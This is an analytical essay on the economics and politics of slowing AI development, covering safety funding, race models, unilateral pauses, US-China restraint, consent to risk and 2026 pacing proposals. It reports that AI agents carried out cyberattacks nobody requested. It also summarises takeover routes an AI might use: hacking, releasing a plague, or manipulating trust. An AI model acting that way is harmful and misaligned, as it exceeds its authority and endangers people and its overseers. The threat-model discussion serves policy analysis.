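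Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, but 1% of American GDP is still about 170 times the total expected for 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) implies that investors will put more than $500 into AI for each dollar of that funding.

A government and a donor should judge the same project differently. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post discussing Jones's paper, objects that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of what American regulators would pay. To match those charities, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the risk to the world's eight billion people by about one in 40,000. For an American government that counts only its own citizens, at $10 million each, a reduction of one in 3.4 million is enough (own calculation).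 Effective altruists who count only people now alive should therefore be harder to persuade to fund AI safety than the American government.

It is also uncertain whether money can buy safety on the scale Jones has in mind. Manifund describes one small fund that received 581 applications for $1 million and supported 33 of them, and another that recommended $63 million in grants after planning for $14 million to $28 million. These figures suggest there is demand for more funding, but they don't show how much the grants improved safety. Research on controlling AI also can't grow a hundredfold without far more trained researchers. Governments could spend large sums sooner on air filtration, vaccine factories and secure software, which rely more on equipment and on skills that many people already have.

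### Speeding up defences

Differential progress, also called differential technological development, aims to build defences before the dangers arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built on the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called his version d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He wants people to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without giving a central authority more power. His examples include air filters, tests that detect a new virus in sewage, secure operating systems and tools that help people spot false claims online.

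In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin connects these defences to AI. An AI that tried to take over might hack the world's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Better computer security, disease control and public information would make each route harder. These defences would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, because they also protect against human hackers and natural viruses.

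Suppose AI will let terrorists design plagues in five years, but defences will take ten years at the current budget of $20 billion a year. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe during the five-year gap is 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% in total. If doubling the budget halves the time needed, the defences will be ready when the threat arrives, at an extra cost of $100 billion, or about $290 per American. Delaying AI by five years would give the same protection, but under Cowen's forecast it would cost each person about a year's income (own calculation). If clinical trials limit the time saved to two years, the world would still be exposed for three years, with a total risk of about 1.5%, and removing that risk would require some delay to AI.

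Buterin hopes to appeal to both camps by describing d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective e/acc, and to effective altruists as their own idea with more emphasis on democracy. Crawford liked differential progress but couldn't tell what anyone would do to bring it about, and d/acc partly answers that question. For example, an engineer who wants to build things and a donor who fears a pandemic can both support better air filters.

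They are less likely to agree about the dangerous technologies. Buterin found the criticism from people in AI safety most compelling. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so someone would also have to slow AI down. Buterin accepts that this may be necessary, and would start by making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Andreessen, who likens the deaths from slower AI to murder, could hardly accept such a policy as a form of accelerationism.

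Defence also works better against people who misuse AI than against a superintelligence with aims of its own. Buterin doubts that people with ordinary tools could keep up with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, and he suggests connecting human brains to computers, which is far more speculative than filtering air. Some technologies are also hard to classify as safe or dangerous, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus.

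### Why so little money goes to safety

Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, discussed this shortage of money in a lecture in May 2026, which appeared as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He describes the risk of extinction as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets produce too much of the former and too little of the latter. He gives five reasons:

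- People who are not yet born can't vote or pay for their own protection.
- Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each hopes that others will pay.
- Companies can sell a more powerful AI, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals and the public.
- Nobody knows the true risk, and official estimates may be too low.
- A politician gets little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen.

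These reasons don't all explain American behaviour equally well. A $1 billion project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to Americans now alive, but only about $280 million to Australians (own calculation, at $10 million per life). Australia therefore has reason to wait for someone else to pay, while the United States would gain by paying alone, even if it ignored foreigners and future generations. More likely explanations for low American spending are that people don't see the disasters that prevention averts, and that they doubt the projects work, a reason missing from Leigh's list. The risk is also uncertain, and could be lower than the estimates as well as higher.

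Leigh calls the usual opposition between growth and regulation "too crude". He thinks governments should ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate, as well as output and jobs. A rule that slows one line of research may still leave people better off if it lowers the chance of losing everything.

Safety research also needs funding, and relying on philanthropy leaves it dependent on a few donors. One is the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund estimates will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products it wants to make safer. Buterin's liability rules would put more of the cost on those who create the danger, but only for disasters that leave someone able to sue and someone able to pay.

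Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips that run AI and spending the money on safety research. If worldwide AI investment is $1 trillion a year, a 10% tax on all of it would raise $100 billion, provided investment didn't fall (own calculation). A tax on chips alone would need a higher rate to raise as much. A chip tax would also slow growth somewhat by making AI more expensive to build, and if only one country imposed it, companies might build their data centres elsewhere.

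## Allowing for rivals who do not slow down

Most of the calculations so far assume that one planner decides for the whole world, but several companies and governments decide separately, and each controls only its own speed. Under Cowen's forecast, a one-year delay costs each American about $19,000 in income over thirty years. At $10 million per life, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.19 percentage points. It would easily be worthwhile if every developer waited and the risk fell by a full point, but not if only American developers waited and the risk fell by 0.1 points (own calculation).

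Slowing down alone can raise the risk of catastrophe if a less careful rival takes the lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. Chinese developers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. He keeps building it because he thinks other companies' models would improve even if he stopped.

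### Why companies race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of winning the large reward for reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm no matter which one causes it.

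When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

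Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 60 units, and otherwise gives the winner a prize of 10. A firm without rivals would expect to lose 4 units by building it, so it would not. If three rivals are going to build it anyway, a firm expects to lose 12 units by staying out and 10 by joining with a one-in-four chance of winning (own calculation). All four firms therefore race, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI.

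Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because developers can invest more in safety as well as speed, but raises that chance if there are more. The chip tax that Jones suggested would delay AGI, but could therefore make it more dangerous in an industry with few firms, though the revenue might fund enough safety research to compensate. It is hard to tell whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, because company leaders who warn about AI while investing billions may be racing despite expecting a loss, or may think the gains are worth the danger.

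Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some conditions. Mergers reduce the pressure to hurry, and Dziuda suggests combining them with support for the remaining firms. A public project that prioritizes safety can encourage private firms to be more careful. A single firm can also help by convincingly committing to move more cautiously, because its rivals then slow down too. The firms may all end up better off, so a firm can have selfish reasons to ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

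These results depend on firms recognising the danger. A developer who thinks catastrophe is impossible has no reason to spend more on safety when a rival slows down, and may overtake that rival instead.

### How much a lead is worth

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down on its own. It "burns a lead" by using its advantage over rivals to do safety work without falling behind. It "drops out of the race" if it slows down even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is giving only his own views.

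Suppose a careful developer could launch superintelligence today with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would cut the risk to 15%. A less careful rival will launch as soon as it can, at a risk of 30%. In the first two rows of the table, if the first launch succeeds, it ends the danger from the other developer.

| | Total risk if the careful developer launches now | Total risk if it pauses for a year |
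|---|---|---|
| Rival is 18 months behind | 20% | 15% |
| Rival is 6 months behind | 20% | 30% |
| Rival is 6 months behind, and both launch unless the first launch kills everyone | 44% | 40.5% |

*Own calculation. In the last row the two launches fail independently of each other.*

A one-year pause makes everyone safer if the developer has an 18-month lead, but if the lead is only six months, the rival launches first and the total risk rises by half. A developer unsure of its lead should pause for the full year only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. It could also pause for just five months of safety work, which would lower the risk to 17.7% and keep it ahead of a rival six months behind.

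In the last row, pausing lowers the risk even though the rival launches first, because both systems will exist either way and the pause makes one of them safer. The case for staying ahead therefore depends on the winner being able to stop others from launching dangerous AI, and anyone who wants a careful company to win needs to explain how it would do that. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as ending in a gamble on such a "pivotal act".

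The value of a lead also depends on its length. At the rates Bostrom assumes for safety work on a finished system, using up a six-month lead removes 36% of the risk, a two-month lead 18% and a one-month lead 10% (own calculation). CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race between two teams to Jones's simpler model. Utility is logarithmic, the team that uses AI more wins (after counting any head start), and the loser gets 30% less consumption than the winner. The leading team can stop after 40 years, as Jones's single planner does, only if its head start is long enough that the other team would rather lose than overtake it. In the model, that requires a head start of 3.6 years of AI use. With half that head start, the leader runs AI for 139 years, humanity's chance of survival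 drops from 67% to 25%, and expected welfare is lower than if nobody had built AI.

Currie's formula leaves out the extra growth that the second team would gain by overtaking. Including it raises the necessary head start from 3.6 years to about 29 (own calculation). Near the planner's best stopping point, a few more years of AI bring almost as much benefit as harm, so the second team loses very little by overtaking. A longer lead still makes the outcome safer, but a short one allows much less caution than the thesis suggests.

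### The dispute over stopping alone

Alexander (2026) gave the argument about unilateral restraint its current name in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop developing it even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to follow Plan C. They would pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, do safety research on almost superintelligent systems, and release the result just before less careful companies catch up.

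Alexander fears that SURA would sacrifice this fallback for little or no improvement in the odds of a global pause. If everyone who takes the danger seriously has already left, the people who worry about it least will reach superintelligence first.

Decker adds that monitoring AI and delaying risky steps are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. This fits the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that firms spend a smaller share on safety when they have more competitors. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks AI is years away from being able to kill everyone, so he believes a pause today would waste the lead.

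Decker also claims that any pause would become permanent because nobody can prove AI is safe, but this argument is weaker. He grants that people communicate well enough without proof that they understand one another, and a pause could likewise end without proof that AI is safe. In both Binder's and Bostrom's models, the planner launches while some risk remains. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people would hardly forget about a technology this valuable.

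In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) starts from the rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that humanity's chances depend heavily on the fallback. But he doubts that stopping usually hurts the fallback, because resignations draw attention to the danger and a leading company that keeps advancing uses up time that everyone needs.

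Irving (2026) makes the most practical proposal for stopping, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. In the example above, a developer six months ahead could try this for three months. Even if nobody else paused, the risk would fall from 20% to 18.6% and the developer would still be first. The pause could last much longer if others joined it.

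Irving's version answers most of Alexander's and Decker's objections to stopping. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when to use the lead. Alexander would save it for the end, when safety research may be most productive. That is reasonable if the lead lasts until then and the company does stop, but stopping then would cost it far more money. A commitment to pause also slows rivals only if they believe it. They have little reason to believe a company that has never paused, and a short early pause would give them some evidence that it will pause again.

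In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to saying that "we are the good guys" and must therefore accelerate. Every side can say this, he argues, so every side ends up accelerating. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that Plan C is only his second choice and accepts that the companies might fail to arrange their pause.

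This is a fair account of what Alexander wants, but until the pause comes, rivals see only a company trying to get further ahead. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, writes that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thinks everyone should have cheap and open access to it, so a wider American lead gives him a reason to work harder.

### China and restraint by agreement

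Cowen's call for the United States to go "full steam ahead" applies the same reasoning to countries. The strongest version of the argument is that if America stopped, China would carry on, perhaps less carefully, and an authoritarian government might then gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down carries this risk.

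But the argument assumes that China will rush whatever America does. Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country is going to rush, rushing is better. If the other will go slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so even a selfish government may prefer to go slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does better by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other side does.

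Whether America should go slowly depends as much on how bad a Chinese-led future would be as on whether China would keep its word to do the same. Suppose the American government values a future led by America at 100, one led by China at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. America should then go slowly if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that China will too. An agreement with inspections could raise that confidence. But if the government values a Chinese-led future at less than about 11, and a shared one halfway between that and 100, it should rush even if it is certain that China will go slowly (own calculation).

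Carlsmith expects an agreement to hold for a few years but doubts that it could last for decades. Inspectors can find large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow the secret project, though AI that automates research could speed it up.

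Deciding when to resume development is another problem. Within one country, a regulator can confidentially review a company's safety evidence and then approve its next system. If rival countries inspected each other's projects, the inspectors might pass the leading project's secrets to their own governments. Either the leader would have to give up much of its advantage, or the countries would have to agree to stop development without a way to approve it later.

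Enforcement also has dangers. Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power, for example if one international project built all advanced AI or one country used military dominance to make the others stop. Finding every secret research project might require frightening levels of surveillance, and attacks on data centres could lead to war between great powers. A badly designed pause could also provoke a backlash or create an "overhang", in which progress builds up and then reaches an unprepared society all at once.

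Carlsmith still wants governments to prepare to slow AI down, and he supports much stricter domestic rules than his employer now faces. He thinks even a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, because the first years of extra safety research should reduce risk the most. But he accepts that the available ways of slowing down could be worse than going ahead, even if a significant risk of losing control of AI remains.

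## Deciding who may accept the risk for everyone

A favourable expected value does not by itself give anyone the right to take a gamble for other people. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, but the launch would expose eight billion people to the risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it.

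### Cowen's bet

In January 2022 Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian. He felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its expected value. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it double or nothing.

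Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway, and he asked how anyone could know the odds. But he was willing to "take the pure hypothetical". When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Six months later, in another episode of Conversations with Tyler, Cowen told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried had said yes and wanted to "bite this bullet", which is firmer than anything Bankman-Fried said in the transcript. Still, Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, was defending the gamble against objections from Cowen, an advocate of growth.

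Ten rounds raise expected value by 22% but leave only about a 0.1% chance that anything survives, as with the bet that Cowen later put to MacAskill. All the value lies in that unlikely case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Better odds only postpone the problem. Cowen also offered MacAskill a 90% chance of winning each round, but over 200 rounds, which leaves about a one-in-1.4-billion chance of survival (own calculations).

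This objection is strong against risk neutrality but weaker against any single gamble. A patient may sensibly accept one operation with a 5% risk of death, although fifty such operations would kill 92% of patients. The patient can stop after one, but a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because the next round always looks as good as the last. Developers also release AI systems one after another, so a government could approve a series of small risks without considering the total. If five successive systems each carry a 1% risk of extinction, the risk to weigh against their combined gains is 4.9% (own calculation).

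A single round of Cowen's game lowers expected value unless the second Earth is worth at least 96% as much as the first (own calculation). Bankman-Fried himself noted that people might have settled the second Earth anyway, which could reduce its added value below that threshold. MacAskill said he would need much better odds because he gives weight to several moral theories, some of which condemn the bet.

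The people at risk would also gain nothing by winning, because the prize is a planet full of strangers. A utilitarian can argue that the strangers' happiness fully makes up for the 49% chance of death, but the people on the first Earth have no reason to agree.

80,000 Hours, which had described Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects, withdrew its praise when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. He had taken risks with his customers' money without asking them, though the conviction doesn't show that his arithmetic was wrong.

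### Consent and compensation

Giving everyone a veto over risks imposed on them would rule out driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. People mostly accept this danger because it is small for each of them, nearly everyone benefits from roads, drivers carry insurance, and voters can change the traffic laws. AI development meets fewer of these conditions. A few companies decide how fast to go, no insurer could pay out after an extinction, and almost four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, with little say over the laws in either country.

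Defenders of strong rights have to say how large a risk of death must be before imposing it on someone violates that person's rights. If no benefit to others could justify any such risk, even driving would be forbidden. Cowen, who treats rights as nearly absolute, faces the same problem, and he doesn't say whether a 1% chance of killing everyone would violate them.

Economists often approve of a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no money changes hands. Compensation after an extinction is impossible, so developers would have to pay in advance. Jones's method values a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, so paying every American that amount would cost about $34 trillion. For a 0.01% risk, the total would be about $340 billion (own calculation). These sums may be too low, because regulators derive the value of a life partly from the pay of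 people who choose dangerous jobs, and people may want more money for a danger that someone else imposes on them.

It would cost less to compensate the losers with a larger share of the gains if AI goes well, because a catastrophe would kill winners and losers together. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone at once, and otherwise raises people's welfare over the rest of their lives by 5% on average. The table shows why this average gain isn't enough.

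| | Gain if AI goes well | Change in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Better-placed half of the population | 9% | +5.7% |
| Other half | 1% | −2.0% |
| Everyone, if they share the gains equally | 5% | +1.9% |

*Own calculation. Death counts as zero welfare.*

Going ahead has a favourable expected value in both cases, but only the equal division gives everyone a selfish reason to accept the gamble. The second group would have to gain at least 3.1% to break even. Poorer people may be willing to take more risk to get richer, but only if the money reaches them. Many Americans do not expect everyone to benefit, according to a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

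A promise to share the gains later is also only as reliable as the government that makes it. Foreigners would have to rely on a government they can't vote out, and people not yet born can't agree to anything.

### The people who would die waiting

Growth advocates can reply that holding back progress also harms people without their consent. A cancer patient whom a new drug would have saved never agreed to a pause, and neither did a family that stays poor for longer. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.08% risk of killing everyone (own calculation).

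One answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Many people believe this, and it explains why a company may not poison one person to pay for another's medicine. It is less convincing when a government bans a treatment that works, because the government is actively preventing people from getting it. A pause on AI lies somewhere between these cases, since the treatments it might delay don't exist yet and developers may never produce them.

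The growth advocates are therefore right that a pause needs a justification too, since pausing also means deciding for others. But it doesn't follow that developers may go ahead. A mistaken pause is final for those who die during it, but the survivors can end it, whereas a mistaken launch may leave nobody alive to correct the mistake.

The growth advocates' reply also depends on how much AI would help the people they cite. If the first products mainly help rich companies cut their wage bills, the needs of dying patients are a weak reason to build AI quickly.

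### What safety regulators tolerate

Governments already let companies impose some risk of death on the public. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates danger from work, explains how it decides how much risk to allow. It describes three kinds of rule. An equity-based rule gives everyone the same minimum protection, whatever the benefits of the activity. A utility-based rule compares costs with benefits, as the break-even risk does. A technology-based rule requires the best available precautions. HSE finds fault with using any one of these alone and combines them.

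Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below a much lower limit, it usually requires no further precautions. Between the two, companies must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of further ones would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained.

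| Event | Highest tolerable probability per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| Radiation accidents at one nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 |

*The first three limits are HSE's. HSE regards an individual risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable.*

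The nuclear limit comes from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It applies to all such accidents at the site taken together, and covers both immediate deaths and later deaths from cancer.

Spread evenly over twenty years, the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% comes to about 1 in 390 a year, which is 26 times the limit for the public. It would meet the limit only if spread over some 500 years (own calculation). A developer might prefer to use the longer period, but ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a case that relies only on averaging a temporary danger over a longer period, and to be wary of operators who keep extending a period of raised risk. Both warnings are relevant to AI because its main danger may come during a short transition.

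The comparison with AI is imperfect. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says they rarely matter in practice, because most industries do much better. For example, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million from 1994 to 1999. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 5% figure is an opinion about machines that don't exist yet.

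The limits on large accidents are even harder to apply. HSE based its figure on the industrial sites at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a stadium crush, so it is even less likely to be valid for human extinction. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year (own calculation). No developer could show that an AI system met that limit, so insisting on it amounts to asking for a ban.

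Unlike a chemical plant, AI might also greatly reduce the ordinary risk of death, for example by curing ageing. HSE puts that risk at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. If AI halved it, as in Jones's example, a person could face the extra danger of 1 in 390 and still be less likely to die each year than before. HSE accepts this kind of reasoning for electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. However, electricity had a long record of saving lives when HSE wrote this, while AI's medical benefits are mostly a forecast. Electrical accidents also kill people separately, without threatening everyone else's survival as an AI catastrophe could.

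HSE's method is more useful for AI than its numbers are. A legislature could first set a risk that no developer may exceed, and then require developers below it to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Using the break-even risk alone would instead let a large enough benefit justify almost any danger. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is for operators of major chemical sites, a company whose risk is above the limit must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost".

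Britain's Health and Safety Executive can call a risk "tolerable" even if some people object. It uses the word for a risk that society as a whole will live with to gain certain benefits, confident that it is properly controlled. Parliament discussed the industrial danger at Canvey Island, and ministers judged it only just tolerable after improvements. Those ministers answered to voters, including people living nearby, but no official answers to everyone whom advanced AI would endanger.

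### What opinion polls can settle

The British limits grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the inquiry's 1986 report said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* likewise tells decision makers to involve the public as well as do a cost-benefit analysis.

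Most American adults think AI is developing too fast in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

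Other polls have found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in a February poll. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while only 19% called the pace about right. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn more people from "about right" than from "too quickly", which suggests that the main result doesn't depend much on the wording.

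The evidence about age is less consistent. Bostrom's reasoning implies that young people should want a later launch than old people. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, as he would predict. But YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

People who answer "too fast" may also have very different opinions about catastrophe. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone who mainly fears losing a job may want retraining or higher taxes on AI companies, and neither would make extinction less likely. Most Americans also don't think AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2026) found that 39% did, while 52% thought it does equal amounts of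 both.

In a poll reported by Fox News that came closer to offering a real choice, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development sounds attractive when the question leaves out its drawbacks. The voters also disagreed about who should regulate AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

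These polls are good evidence that the American public has not quietly accepted the present pace of AI development. They can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because most respondents know less about that than the experts, and the experts disagree. They also don't measure how much people would pay to be safer.

A more useful poll would ask some people whether they would give up $19,000, the cost of a year's delay under Cowen's forecast, to lower the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, and ask others whether they would do so for 0.05 points. People who value their lives as regulators do would break even at about 0.19 points, so they should accept the first offer and refuse the second. If most people in both groups accepted, a legislature would have grounds for a stricter limit than the standard calculation supports. The poll would still cover only Americans, who make up about 4%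 of the people at risk.

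## Judging the slowdown measures of 2026

To judge a proposal for slowing AI, a policymaker needs to know how much growth it gives up, how much risk it might remove, how it could fail and what people would see if it did. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Research can therefore continue under most of the proposals, so they give up less growth than a full stop but also reduce risk less.

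### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did.

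Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and delay would postpone those cures. If they would prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile (own calculation). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15–25%. On that estimate, a year of delay would need to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk.

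At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about states and liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough.

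Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, expresses the same doubt in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research while the two governments negotiate.

The two men disagree mainly about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If it removes half of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls to 1% in a little over four years. If it removes a tenth each year, the same reduction takes 28 years, and Amodei's extra two years would lower the risk only to about 16% (own calculation).

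### The six-week delay

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The delay would do the most harm if AI would end all deaths and the delay postponed this by the full six weeks. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 7 million would die in those 42 days. That is 0.09% of humanity, so the delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, six more weeks of it would cut a 20% risk by 0.24 points but a 5% risk by only 0.06 points (own calculations). The delay would then be worthwhile at a 20% risk but not at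 5%.

The delay is unlikely to postpone advanced AI by six weeks, because Anthropic is still doing research and its rivals are still training models. Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the benefits are delayed by the same amount, the number of lives lost falls to between 340,000 and 510,000, and the break-even reduction in risk falls to about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000.

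The benefit of having more time shrinks in proportion, but the benefit of the safety work may not. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work (own calculation), however little the delay affects the rest of the industry. Better security, which could stop a thief from copying the finished model, is also useful regardless of that effect. The delay is therefore best judged by what Anthropic's staff achieve during it.

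Under Cowen's growth forecast, a six-week delay costs each American about $2,200 over thirty years, and a delay of two or three days costs $100 to $160. At $10 million per life, the longer delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points, and the shorter one if it reduces the risk by about 0.001 percentage points (own calculation). Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept even smaller reductions.

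The delay could fail if the company only relabelled a normal gap between training runs, as another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests it may have. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check this by looking at how the company used its computers and staff in those weeks. The delay would also fail if the time went to safety work that changed nothing, in which case the next model would misbehave in tests about as often as the last.

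### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model. During that time, nobody could use the model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Waiting periods delay progress less than it might seem, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait after each model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland projects that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of almost all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

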